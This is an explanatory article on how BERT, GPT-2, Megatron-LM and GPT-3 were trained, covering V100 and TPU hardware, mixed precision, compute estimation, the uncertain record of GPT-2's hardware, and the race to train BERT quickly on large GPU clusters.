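# How BERT, GPT-2, Megatron-LM and GPT-3 were trained, and what V100 clusters had to do with it

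## The V100 GPU and how training compute is measured

BERT, GPT-2, Megatron-LM and GPT-3 are language models, programs that learn from a large body of text to predict words. Google released BERT in 2018, the chipmaker Nvidia built Megatron-LM in 2019, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The models grew quickly, from a little over 300 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in BERT to 1.5 billion in GPT-2, 8 billion in Megatron-LM and 175 billion in GPT-3, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

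Training a model like this means repeating one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts tokens hidden from it. A formula then combines the errors into a single number, the loss. The backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. Software called the optimizer uses them to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nearly all the arithmetic in both passes is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do far faster than ordinary processors. From 2017 until 2020, Nvidia's top GPU for this work was the V100.

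### The chip

Nvidia announced the V100 in May 2017 and promised to deliver the first ones that summer. At launch it had 16 GB of memory and drew up to 300 watts (Feldman, *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU*, 2017). Nvidia doubled the memory to 32 GB in March 2018 (Feldman, *NVIDIA Refreshes V100 GPUs, Upgrades DGX Lineup*, 2018). The extra memory mattered for language models because a GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory.

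The novelty for AI was a circuit called the tensor core. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. A tensor core does the same with small matrices: it takes three 4 × 4 matrices and computes A × B + C, which comes to 64 multiply-and-add operations in a single tick of the clock. Each V100 has 640 tensor cores and a top clock speed of 1.53 GHz, according to NVIDIA (2017) in its whitepaper on the chip. Since a multiply-and-add counts as two operations, the peak speed is

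640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9 ≈ 125 × 10^12 operations per second,

or 125 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The chip's 5,120 ordinary cores, at one multiply-and-add each per tick, reach 15.7 TFLOPS in single precision. So a program that uses the tensor cores has eight times as much arithmetic available to it as one that doesn't.

The 125 teraFLOPS figure is a peak at the highest clock speed, and NVIDIA's own documents vary slightly. Its July 2017 datasheet listed 120. The whitepaper published the following month gave 125 for the chip but 960 for a server with eight of them, or 120 each. NVIDIA (2019) lists 112 for the PCIe version and 130 for the later V100S. These differences don't change any estimate by much, but they can explain why two sources disagree by a few percent about the same run.

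### Mixed precision

To reach the 125 TFLOPS, a program has to give the tensor cores 16-bit numbers, a format called half precision or FP16. Training had usually used 32-bit numbers, called single precision or FP32. Halving the bits also halves the memory and data traffic, but FP16 carries only about three significant decimal digits. Its largest value is 65,504, and any magnitude well below 2^-24 (about 0.00000006) becomes zero.

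*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train in FP16 anyway. The method does most of the arithmetic in FP16 but keeps a master copy of the model's weights (nearly all of its parameters) in FP32. At each step the program rounds the master copy to FP16, runs the forward and backward passes with the rounded weights, and applies the update to the master copy. The copy is necessary because small updates can be lost to rounding in FP16. Neighbouring FP16 numbers just above 1 lie about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0002 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. A thousand such updates would leave the weight unchanged in FP16 but increase it by 0.2 in FP32. When the team trained a Mandarin speech recogniser without the master copy, it lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms; with the copy, it matched ordinary FP32 training.

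Gradients are often tiny too, and many would round to zero during the backward pass. Loss scaling fixes this by multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which, by the chain rule, multiplies every gradient by the same factor. The program then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. One object detector in the same paper failed to train without scaling, but matched its FP32 score with a factor of 8. Rounding errors also build up in long sums, since each addition can introduce one. The V100's tensor cores can limit this by multiplying FP16 numbers but keeping the running total in FP32.

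Storing both copies takes 50% more memory for weights than plain FP32 training does. In the networks of 2017 this hardly mattered, because most of the memory went to activations, the intermediate results that a program saves for the backward pass, and those shrank by half. The total fell by roughly half as well. (With billions of parameters the weights stop being a rounding error in the memory budget.)

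Narang and colleagues tested image, speech and translation networks, and their largest speech model had 215 million parameters, so their results alone didn't show whether mixed precision would work in models a hundred or a thousand times that size. It later did, and the survey *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) reports that mixed precision typically reaches the same loss as FP32 on Nvidia GPUs. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that newer chips often use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which has the range of FP32 and makes loss scaling unnecessary. The V100's tensor cores take FP16 inputs, so teams that used them had to manage that format's narrow range.

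### Many V100s at once

One V100 is far too slow to train a large language model, so a few hundred or a few thousand have to work together. How well they do so depends largely on the connections between them.

Inside a server, V100s exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs. Each V100 has six links, and each link carries 25 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 150 GB/s each way. Nvidia advertises the sum of both directions, 300 GB/s. The DGX-1 server held eight V100s. Its successor, the DGX-2, held sixteen and added switching chips so that any GPU could reach any other at full speed. Nvidia charged $399,000 for the DGX-2.

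Data travels between servers over a network, usually InfiniBand, a type of fast networking common in supercomputers. The DGX-2 had eight InfiniBand ports, each running at 100 gigabits per second. Network speeds are given in bits and NVLink speeds in bytes, so comparing them requires a conversion. A hundred gigabits is 12.5 gigabytes, so the eight ports together moved 100 GB/s each way, shared among sixteen GPUs. That left 6.25 GB/s per GPU, 24 times less than the 150 GB/s over NVLink. The DGX-1 had half the GPUs and half the ports, so its network bandwidth per GPU was the same.

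The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and gets a different share of the batch. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) trained most of its models on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Split across 64 GPUs, that would be eight sequences each. Each GPU runs its own forward and backward pass and computes gradients from only its own eight sequences. The copies of the model must stay identical, so the GPUs have to combine their gradients before updating the weights.

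The all-reduce operation does this by adding up the GPUs' partial results and giving each GPU the total. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and splits each GPU's gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs. The pieces travel round the ring, and each GPU adds its own contribution to a piece before passing it on. After one trip, each GPU holds the complete sum for a different piece, and a second trip distributes these sums to all the GPUs. Each GPU sends a little under twice the size of the gradients in total, and this amount barely changes with the number of GPUs, which is an advantage of the method.

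For a model with a billion parameters, the gradients in FP16 take up 2 GB, so each GPU sends just under 4 GB per step. This takes less than 0.03 seconds at full NVLink speed and about 0.3 seconds through a single 100-gigabit port. Whether 0.3 seconds is a lot depends on how long the arithmetic takes, which can be estimated by counting operations.

### Counting the work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a measure of speed, the number of floating-point operations per second. Many papers write one term when they mean the other.

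Training runs involve so many operations that OpenAI's researchers preferred a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the work done in one day at 10^15 operations per second:

10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A GPU-day is a simpler unit, equal to one GPU running for one day, so a run's GPU-days are its number of GPUs multiplied by its days. It measures hardware time, and converting that to work requires knowing which chip was used and how fast it ran. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of training the same translation model, each requiring 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight P100s, the V100's predecessor, took 3.5 days, or 28 GPU-days. Eight TPU v2 chips, which Google designed for neural networks, took 0.81 days, or about 6.5 chip-days.

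How does anyone know the number of FLOP? Nobody counts them one at a time. The standard shortcut is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

and Brown and colleagues derive the 6 in the caption to their table of training compute. In the forward pass, each token involves one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, because a parameter is an entry in a matrix: the program multiplies it by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2. The backward pass has two jobs. It computes how the loss depends on the parameters, which the optimizer needs, and how the loss depends on the activations, which the program needs in order to continue back to the layer before. Each job is a matrix multiplication of about the same size as the forward one, so each costs another 2. The total is 2 + 4 = 6.

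The second-largest GPT-3 model has 12.85 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 12.85 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP, or 268 petaflop/s-days.

The formula should count only the parameters that each token uses. T5, a Google model, has separate halves for reading and writing text, so Brown and colleagues count only half its parameters as active on any token and multiply by 3 instead of 6.

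The rule also ignores part of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the passage. Attention has parameters, which the rule does count, but it also compares tokens directly with one another, and those comparisons use no parameters at all. Brown and colleagues leave them out because they typically make up less than 10% of the total. A formula from Kaplan and colleagues makes it possible to check. They put the forward cost per token at

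2N + 2 × layers × context × width,

where N is the number of parameters, context is the number of tokens in the passage, and width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. N itself is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the second term by the first, the comparisons add a fraction of context ÷ (12 × width). GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 and a width of 12,288, so they add about 1.4%, which is nothing. The smallest model in the family has a width of only 768, and there full attention would add 22%. (The actual figure is lower, since OpenAI restricted attention in alternate layers to nearby tokens.) So the omission is harmless for precisely the models whose totals people care about most, though a long enough context would change that.

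A smaller ambiguity is what counts as a parameter. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, while many later researchers include them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference in detail. Embeddings make up less than half a percent of the full GPT-3 model but about a third of its smallest version. Despite these ambiguities, researchers still use the rule to set compute budgets, as in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026).

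### Utilization

Operation counting calculates total training compute from the model and the data, while the hardware-time method multiplies the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilization. Utilization is the speed achieved in training divided by the chip's theoretical peak. According to Patterson and colleagues, OpenAI measured 24.6 TFLOPS per V100 while training GPT-3, about 20% of the chip's 125 TFLOPS peak.

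Memory bandwidth is part of the reason a training run may reach only a fifth of the V100's rated speed. A V100 can read 900 GB per second from memory, so to sustain 125 TFLOPS it has to perform about 140 operations for every byte it reads. Large matrix multiplications manage this because they use each number many times. Many of the smaller operations between them use each number only once or twice, which leaves the tensor cores idle.

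Communication between GPUs also lowers utilization. In the billion-parameter example, each GPU handles 8,192 tokens per step, which by the rule takes 4.9 × 10^13 FLOP, or 1.3 seconds at 30% of peak. If the GPUs then spent 0.3 seconds waiting for an all-reduce through one network port, utilization would drop from 30% to about 24%. Good software avoids much of this wait by sending the gradients of some layers while the GPU is still computing others.

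Utilization also depends on which operations are counted. Activations take up so much memory that teams training large models often discard most of them after the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. The usual method repeats the whole forward pass, so the GPU performs 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 the model needs. A run might therefore have a utilization of 30% if only the needed operations are counted, but 40% if the repeated ones are included. Engineers now call these two measures model FLOPs utilization and hardware FLOPs utilization. Older papers often give just a speed or a percentage without saying which operations were counted, and a reader who uses the 40% figure with the number of chips and days to calculate the model's training compute will overstate it by a third.

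With a utilization in hand, converting between hardware time and work is easy. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a V100 running at peak for a day does

125 × 10^12 × 86,400 = 1.08 × 10^19 FLOP,

and at 30% utilization it does 3.2 × 10^18. A petaflop/s-day is therefore eight V100-days at peak and about 27 at 30%. The 268 petaflop/s-days of the 13-billion-parameter model would take roughly 7,100 GPU-days at 30% utilization, but 10,700 at 20%. The utilization is usually the shakiest number in the calculation, and it's one reason why published estimates for V100-era runs disagree.

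The V100 figures apply directly to only two of the four models. Nvidia trained Megatron-LM on V100s, and Brown and colleagues trained every size of GPT-3 on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided. BERT and GPT-2 were first trained on Google's TPUs.

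## BERT and GPT-2 were first trained on Google TPUs, 2018 to 2019

In 2018, people outside Google could use a TPU (tensor processing unit) only by renting one through Google's cloud service. Google's researchers trained BERT on TPUs and published the details. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper gave no such details, and most later accounts of the model's hardware are based on a 2019 Reddit discussion, usually with a mistake in the units.

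### BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters in 12 layers, and BERT-Large has 340 million in 24. The team reports training Base on 4 Cloud TPUs (16 chips) and Large on 16 Cloud TPUs (64 chips). Each run took four days, which makes 64 chip-days for Base and 256 for Large.

The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and has BERT predict them from the words on both sides. BERT therefore has fewer predictions to learn from in the same text than a model that predicts every token, so Devlin and colleagues expected it to need more steps and trained it for a million. To check whether it needed that many, they tested a copy of Base from step 500,000, halfway through training. It scored almost one percentage point lower than the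 final version on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The amount of arithmetic in those four days is harder to pin down. The paper gives a batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, which over a million steps comes to 131 billion tokens. But the team also used sequences of only 128 tokens for 90% of the steps, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. If each batch still held 256 sequences, the total was only 43 billion tokens. By the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, BERT-Large took either

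6 × 340 × 10^6 × 131 × 10^9 ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP

or about 8.7 × 10^19, a third as much.

BERT was trained on second-generation TPUs (v2), which have a peak of 45 TFLOPS per chip, so 64 chips could do at most 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP in four days. That implies utilization of about 27% if the larger token count is right and 9% if the smaller one is. For 2018, 27% would be respectable and 9% poor, which is weak evidence for the larger total. BERT's training compute is still uncertain by a factor of three, even though the run is well documented.

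The 64 TPU chips that trained BERT-Large had a combined peak speed equal to that of only 23 V100s. Many readers at the time still wondered whether anyone but Google could train such a model. Dettmers (2018) addressed the question on his blog and warned against judging the TPU only by how fast it multiplies, since the slowest part of multiplying matrices is loading the numbers from memory.

### Cores, chips and devices

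The BERT paper also states that one Cloud TPU holds four chips, a conversion that helps make sense of how GPT-2 was trained. Each chip has two cores, so a Cloud TPU, the device that customers rented, has eight. Google also linked devices into larger machines called pods, and named slices of a pod by their number of cores. A "v3-512" is therefore 512 third-generation cores, which equals 256 chips or 64 devices.

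People used "TPU" for all of these. Dettmers called the four devices behind BERT-Base "4 TPU pods". Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model* refers to devices as "individual TPUv3's (with 8 cores each)". In the forum thread *Google Now Offering Pods With 1,000 Cloud TPUs to the Public*, a commenter, bit_user, pointed out that the 180 TFLOPS Google advertised for its second-generation TPU was for a board of four chips. The thread's title instead uses "Cloud TPUs" to mean chips, since a full v3 pod has 1,024 chips in 256 devices.

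The v3's speed rating is ambiguous in the same way. Google first rated it at 420 TFLOPS, which is 105 per chip if the figure covers a board of four, while the usual figure today is 123 per chip. That difference of about 15% is small compared with the factor of four between a chip and a device.

### How GPT-2's hardware became known

Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They describe the data (40 GB of text from about 8 million web documents), four model sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and a batch size of 512 with a context of 1,024 tokens. Their description of the model and its training omits the hardware, the duration and the number of steps. Without the number of steps, there is no token count for the compute formula, so an estimate of compute has to start from the hardware.

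Press coverage of the release reported that the hardware was 256 TPU v3 cores, which cost $256 an hour. In *Ask HN*, a 2019 thread on the forum Hacker News, a user called sharemywin asked what it would cost to replicate the model. One reply quoted a tweet that said OpenAI used 256 Cloud TPUs, each of which has several cores, at $8 an hour each. That comes to $2,048 an hour, eight times the press figure. The reply also quoted a Reddit comment that thanked someone for a correction and settled on 32 TPUv3s. The commenter calculated that running them for a week at $8 an hour each would cost $43,000.

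People still quote that sum, $43,000, as the cost of GPT-2. It is a list price multiplied by a number of hours, and what OpenAI paid is unknown. According to the tweet, customers outside Google could rent only one v3 device at a time, so OpenAI probably had a special arrangement to use a machine of that size.

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, June 2019) brought the figure into the research literature. It reports one week of training on "32 TPUv3 chips" and, in a footnote, credits the information to "the authors on Reddit". It estimates the cost at $12,902 to $43,008. The high estimate is 32 × 168 hours × $8 an hour, and the low one uses $2.40 an hour, the discounted rate for machines that Google could take back at any time.

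Later accounts add no independent evidence. Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl*, a page its staff wrote about the largest GPT-2, gives the same 32 chips and 168 hours, crediting one of the model's authors on Reddit. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy said that GPT-2 was trained on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour per chip, for a total of about $43,000 (quoted in Willison 2026). Karpathy helped found OpenAI but was working at Tesla in 2019. He gave no source, and his numbers match those of Strubell and colleagues, who also used the word "chips".

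The half-dozen accounts come from about two sources, the core count in the press and the remarks on Reddit. Only the Reddit remarks can be traced to someone with a named role in the project, and most people know them secondhand.

### 32 devices or 32 chips

The two accounts agree if the 32 TPUs were devices with eight cores each, for a total of 256 cores. If they were chips, there were only 64 cores and the press report was wrong. The prices also suggest they were devices. At $256 an hour for 256 cores, each core cost $1 an hour, so the $8 in everyone's calculation was the hourly price of eight cores, or one device.

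Strubell and colleagues seem to have mixed up the two units, and their own estimate for BERT gives them away. They put BERT-Base at up to $6,912, which is 16 × 96 hours × $4.50. But $4.50 was the hourly price of a v2 device, and the BERT team's 16 chips sat in only four devices. The list price of the run was therefore

4 × 96 × $4.50 = $1,728.

BERT-Large also ran for four days, but on 16 devices, so $6,912 happens to be the right list price for Large. The same confusion between chips and devices didn't affect the cost calculated for GPT-2. The 32 "chips" were actually devices, so multiplying 32 by the price per device gave the right answer, and only the label was wrong.

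The choice of unit changes everything else about the run:

| | 32 devices | 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 128 | 32 |
| Cores | 256 | 64 |
| List price per hour | $256 | $64 |
| List price for 168 hours | $43,008 | $10,752 |
| Chip-days | 896 | 224 |
| Peak work in 168 hours, at 123 TFLOPS per chip | 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| V100s with the same peak speed | 126 | 31 |

Applying the hardware-time method to "32 chips" understates GPT-2's training compute by a factor of four. The mistake is easy to make because Hugging Face and a widely read paper both wrongly use the word "chips".

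The amount of training doesn't show which reading is right, so the case for devices rests on the cores and the prices. If utilization was 30%, a run on 128 chips would have done about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train 1.5 billion parameters on roughly 310 billion tokens. On 32 chips, it would have been about 77 billion tokens. The 40 GB of training text holds some 10 billion tokens at around four bytes each, so OpenAI would have gone through it either 31 times or 8 times, and neither is implausible. The BERT team reports about 40 passes through its own data, and Radford and colleagues found that even their largest model still underfitted the text, meaning that it had more to learn from it.

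In mid-2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to repeat the run by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about a week on a v3-512 that Google lent him for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he calls this machine more powerful than the one OpenAI used. It had twice as many cores as 32 devices and eight times as many as 32 chips. His remark is consistent with both readings, but it fits 32 devices slightly better, because "more powerful" would understate an eightfold difference.

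Leahy also ran short of memory. A v3 chip has 32 GB, or 16 GB for each core. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, as well as the parameter and its gradient. In 32-bit numbers that takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 25 GB for a model of GPT-2's size, not counting activations. Leahy couldn't fit training with Adam into memory even in 16-bit precision, so he switched to Adafactor, which needs less. He assumed that OpenAI had used Adam, but didn't know how it had made the model fit. The available accounts of GPT-2's hardware don't explain this either.

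The $43,000 also covers only the final run. One user in the Hacker News thread suggested multiplying it by 10 or 100 to include earlier experiments. Strubell and colleagues had records of the training jobs for a much smaller language-processing model from their own group. Training it once cost between $52 and $175 at cloud prices, but the whole project took 4,789 jobs and would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000, about 2,000 times as much. That ratio can't carry over to GPT-2, where a full-size experiment took a week on a whole machine, but it shows that the final run can be a very small part of a project's cost.

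### Why people associate both models with the V100

OpenAI and Google both released their models' designs, and much of the later work on them used Nvidia's chips. Google also released BERT's code and trained models. Adapting a trained BERT to a new task took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU or a few hours on a GPU, so researchers who had never used a TPU could work with it. Other teams retrained BERT from scratch on V100s, and Nvidia soon reported doing so in 3.3 days on 64 of them.

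That V100 run also became the basis for a well-known estimate of BERT's energy use. Google had not published the power draw of its TPUs, so Strubell and colleagues left the energy column blank for the original run. They estimated that Nvidia's run used 1,507 kilowatt-hours and emitted 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, which they compared to a flight across the United States. The estimate therefore covers a V100 run that Google had no part in, not BERT's original training on TPUs.

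The confusion about GPT-2 is partly over the name. Nvidia called its 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM model "GPT-2 8B" because it followed GPT-2's design. Nvidia's model has more than five times as many parameters as OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model.

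## Retraining BERT on V100 clusters, 2019 to 2020

BERT-Large fits easily on one V100. Training its 340 million parameters with Adam takes about 5.4 GB of the chip's 32 GB, which leaves the rest for activations. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were therefore able to use plain data parallelism to cut the training time from days to less than an hour. Facebook used a cluster of similar size to train BERT for much longer than Google had.

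### Why more GPUs need bigger batches

Adding GPUs shortens the arithmetic in each step but not the all-reduce. BERT-Large's gradients take up 0.68 GB in FP16, so each GPU sends about 1.4 GB per step. Sending that through a single 100-gigabit port takes 0.11 seconds, no matter how many sequences the GPU has just processed.

The original BERT batch had 256 sequences. If 256 GPUs each take one sequence of 128 tokens, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per GPU, which a V100 running at 50 TFLOPS finishes in 0.005 seconds. It then waits 0.11 seconds for the all-reduce, so it is idle about 95% of the time, and any additional GPUs would have no sequences to process. With a batch of 65,536 sequences on 1,024 GPUs, each GPU gets 64 sequences and the arithmetic takes 0.33 seconds. Software can then overlap much of the all-reduce with the backward pass.

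A slow network makes the problem worse. Lin, Li and Pekhimenko (2020), in *Multi-node Bert-pretraining*, trained BERT-Large on 256 of Nvidia's cheaper T4 GPUs, connected by a 10-gigabit network. They gained almost no speed by going from one single-GPU machine to two, because communication took up nearly half the time. They therefore used gradient accumulation, in which each GPU processes four batches in a row and adds up the gradients before exchanging them. This cuts communication to a quarter but also quadruples the effective batch size.

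The way to use a big cluster is to make the batch bigger, but beyond some point bigger batches train worse. The gradient from a batch is an average over its sequences, and it differs from the gradient over all the text by random noise. Quadrupling the batch halves the noise. With a more reliable direction, the optimizer can take larger steps and so needs fewer of them. But once the noise is small, adding more sequences hardly improves the gradient estimate. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) describes a critical batch size, past which doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps needed. A team that halves the steps anyway, to keep the amount of text the same, will tend to lose accuracy.

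Larger steps can also make training diverge. The loss shoots up if the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each update, is too high.

### How LAMB scales each layer's update

You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, designed an optimizer called LAMB to make these larger steps safe. It is a modification of Adam, and each step goes as follows:

1. Average the gradient g over the whole batch.
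2. Update Adam's two running averages for every parameter: m becomes 0.9m + 0.1g, and v becomes 0.999v + 0.001g².
3. Divide m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t, where t is the number of the step. Both averages start at zero, and this corrects for that early in training.
4. Compute the proposed update u = m/√v + λw. Here w is the current weight, and the small term λw, called weight decay, pulls it towards zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
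5. For each layer separately, measure the size of its weights, ‖w‖, and the size of its proposed update, ‖u‖. Both are the square root of a sum of squares. Then change the layer's weights to

w − η × (‖w‖ / ‖u‖) × u,

where η is the learning rate.

Adam subtracts η × u from a layer's weights, where η is the learning rate and u is the proposed update. The extra factor in LAMB makes the size of the change equal to η × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the size of the layer's weights, so every layer changes by the same fraction of its own size. If two layers both have proposed updates of size 10 and the learning rate is 0.01, Adam moves each layer by 0.1. That is 0.1% of a layer with weights of size 100, but 5% of a layer with weights of size 2. LAMB moves both by 1%. With Adam, the learning rate has to be low enough for the layer that is most easily destabilized, so the others learn more slowly than they could.

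Yang You and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, from 0.000625 for 512 sequences to 0.005 for 32,768. They also lengthened the warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate climbs from zero, until it took up a fifth of the steps. They tested the models on SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and its F1 score measures how much that answer overlaps with the right one. Google's published BERT-Large scored 90.4. With LAMB and a batch of 32,768, BERT scored 91.5 after only 15,625 steps, and training took 101 minutes on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. With Adam, even after tuning, it scored 88.1 at a batch of 16,384.

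Those 15,625 steps cover 512 million sequences, twice as many as the BERT paper describes, because You and colleagues used a baseline batch size of 512 rather than 256.

Nado and colleagues later showed that BERT could train on very large batches without LAMB's layer-by-layer scaling. Using Adam, they got 91.6 at a batch of 32,768 and 90.5 at 65,536, the latter in 7,818 steps. They tuned Adam more thoroughly than You and colleagues had, and they found two faults in Google's public BERT code, which the earlier Adam runs had used. The code left out the correction in step 3, and its learning rate jumped at the end of the warm-up. The weak scores in those earlier runs therefore came at least partly from the code and the tuning. LAMB was still useful in 2019, because it worked at these batch sizes and no published Adam recipe did.

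NVIDIA found, however, that BERT failed to converge as expected unless the program also normalized the gradients before the update, a step that You and colleagues hadn't described. With its own version, NVIDIA used batches of 65,536 short sequences and 32,768 long ones. Compared with Adam at a batch size of 256, this made training 27% faster on a single DGX-2 and up to 17 times faster on clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs. Large batches help more on clusters because a single server loses little time exchanging gradients over NVLink, while a cluster depends on its network.

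### Short sequences first, long ones later

BERT trains on sequences of 128 tokens for the first 90% of its steps and on the full 512 for the rest. This saves time, but only partly because attention takes less computation on shorter sequences.

DeepSpeed (2020), the team behind Microsoft's training software of the same name, measured both lengths on one V100. It processed 272 short sequences per second but only 52 long ones. A long sequence therefore took 5.2 times as long as a short one, but it had only four times as many tokens, so each token took about 30% longer to process. Most of the time saved by using short sequences comes from their having fewer tokens. At those speeds, 512 million sequences would take one V100 about 31 days in two phases and 114 days if all of them were long.

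BERT's training can't skip the second phase, which uses longer sequences, because the model learns a separate embedding for each position. The first phase never uses positions 129 to 512, so their embeddings remain untrained. Lin and colleagues say the purpose of the second phase is to train them.

Short sequences also leave memory for bigger batches. Yang You and colleagues could fit at most 32,768 long sequences in a batch on their TPUs, but they used batches of 65,536 short ones, which cut the total time to 76 minutes. Switching from short to long sequences made training unstable, so they restarted the learning rate from zero and warmed it up again. The final score was 90.6, almost a point below that of the 101-minute run and just above Google's original.

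### The V100 timings

The earliest V100 figure is the one from the previous section, 64 GPUs for 79.2 hours, or 211 GPU-days. Strubell and colleagues, who cite Nvidia for it, describe the hardware as four DGX-2H servers and label the model BERT-Base in their table. The label is probably wrong, because the token counts in the BERT paper imply that the GPUs would have run at only 1% to 4% of their peak when training BERT-Base. Even for BERT-Large, which is three times the size, the figure would be only 4% to 12%.

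The energy estimate for that run may be wrong too. Strubell and colleagues put the power at 12,042 watts, or 188 watts per GPU with the CPUs included, but Nvidia rates each V100 in a DGX-2H at 450 watts.

Later in 2019 NVIDIA announced that it had trained BERT-Large in 2.8 days on one DGX-2, which has sixteen V100s. This run was faster than the earlier one despite using a quarter as many GPUs, and it took 44.8 GPU-days instead of 211. Software or a change of recipe must explain the difference, since the chips were the same generation and the earlier run had more powerful servers. LAMB can't account for much of it if it gained only 27% on one server.

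The same announcement reported a training time of 53 minutes on 1,472 V100s in 92 DGX-2H servers, or 54.2 GPU-days. The cluster had 92 times as many chips as a single DGX-2 and used about a fifth more GPU time. This comparison somewhat understates the extra GPU time needed for scaling, because the DGX-2H runs its V100s at higher power than the DGX-2 does.

NVIDIA later reduced the time on the same 1,472 GPUs to 47 minutes, without giving a reason. It listed eight InfiniBand adapters per server instead of the earlier ten, but it now called them "compute adapters", so it may only have stopped counting two used for storage. It also reported two smaller runs on DGX-2H servers, which allow a fairer test of scaling. Going from 256 GPUs to 1,024 cut the time from 236 minutes to 67, a speedup of 3.5 times, against an ideal of 4. The 256-GPU run used 42.0 GPU-days, less than the run on a single DGX-2.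 Spreading work over more GPUs can't save GPU time by itself, so the saving must have come from the newer software, the faster servers or both.

Microsoft took the record in May 2020, when its DeepSpeed library trained BERT-Large in 44 minutes on 1,024 V100s. Nvidia had taken 67 minutes with the same number of chips. Microsoft used ordinary DGX-2 servers, so the gain came from software. It had rewritten the GPU code for BERT's layers. A V100 normally writes the result of each small operation to its main memory and reads it back for the next one. DeepSpeed merged many of these operations, which kept the intermediate results in much faster on-chip memory. Each GPU reached 64 TFLOPS on short sequences, about half the V100's peak, and 53 on long ones. The team's first post, *The Fastest and Most Efficient BERT Training through Optimized Transformer Kernels* (2020), had reported a top speed of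 66.

Two smaller changes removed waste. The program had been computing a prediction for every token, although BERT learns only from the 15% selected for prediction. Skipping the rest saved 5.4% of the total time. Loading data had taken another 4%, and doing it in the background while the GPUs worked eliminated almost all of that delay.

DeepSpeed also changed the model slightly. It moved layer normalization, which keeps activations in a steady range, to the start of each block, because the original arrangement was unstable at batches of around 64,000. The post credits this change with faster convergence, and the timings suggest the effect was large. At DeepSpeed's top speeds, the 512 million sequences of the LAMB recipe would take 31 GPU-days, but its run on a single DGX-2 took only 22. So DeepSpeed probably reached its target, an F1 score of 90.5, with less training. Its lead over Nvidia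 would then come partly from faster code and partly from a model that needed fewer sequences.

Amazon's attempt shows how close these runs were to the limit on batch size. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Large Batch Optimization of BERT Pretraining in 54 minutes*, used 1,536 V100s in Amazon's cloud and batches of about 96,000 short sequences. LAMB diverged at that size. The square-root rule called for a learning rate of 0.01 at a batch of 128,000, which they found too high to train with at all. They switched to a modified optimizer, LANS, and kept the learning rate at a lower maximum for longer. It worked, with a score of 90.6 after 4,301 steps, but the run used more GPU time than any other sub-hour run, even though it processed about a quarter fewer sequences than the LAMB recipe.

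| Company | V100s | Servers | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64 | 4 DGX-2H | 79.2 hours | 211.2 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 1 DGX-2 | 2.8 days | 44.8 |
| Nvidia | 1,472 | 92 DGX-2H | 53 minutes | 54.2 |
| Nvidia | 256 | 16 DGX-2H | 236 minutes | 42.0 |
| Nvidia | 1,024 | 64 DGX-2H | 67 minutes | 47.6 |
| Nvidia | 1,472 | 92 DGX-2H | 47 minutes | 48.0 |
| Microsoft | 16 | 1 DGX-2 | 33 hours 13 minutes | 22.1 |
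| Microsoft | 64 | 4 DGX-2 | 8 hours 41 minutes | 23.2 |
| Microsoft | 256 | 16 DGX-2 | 144 minutes | 25.6 |
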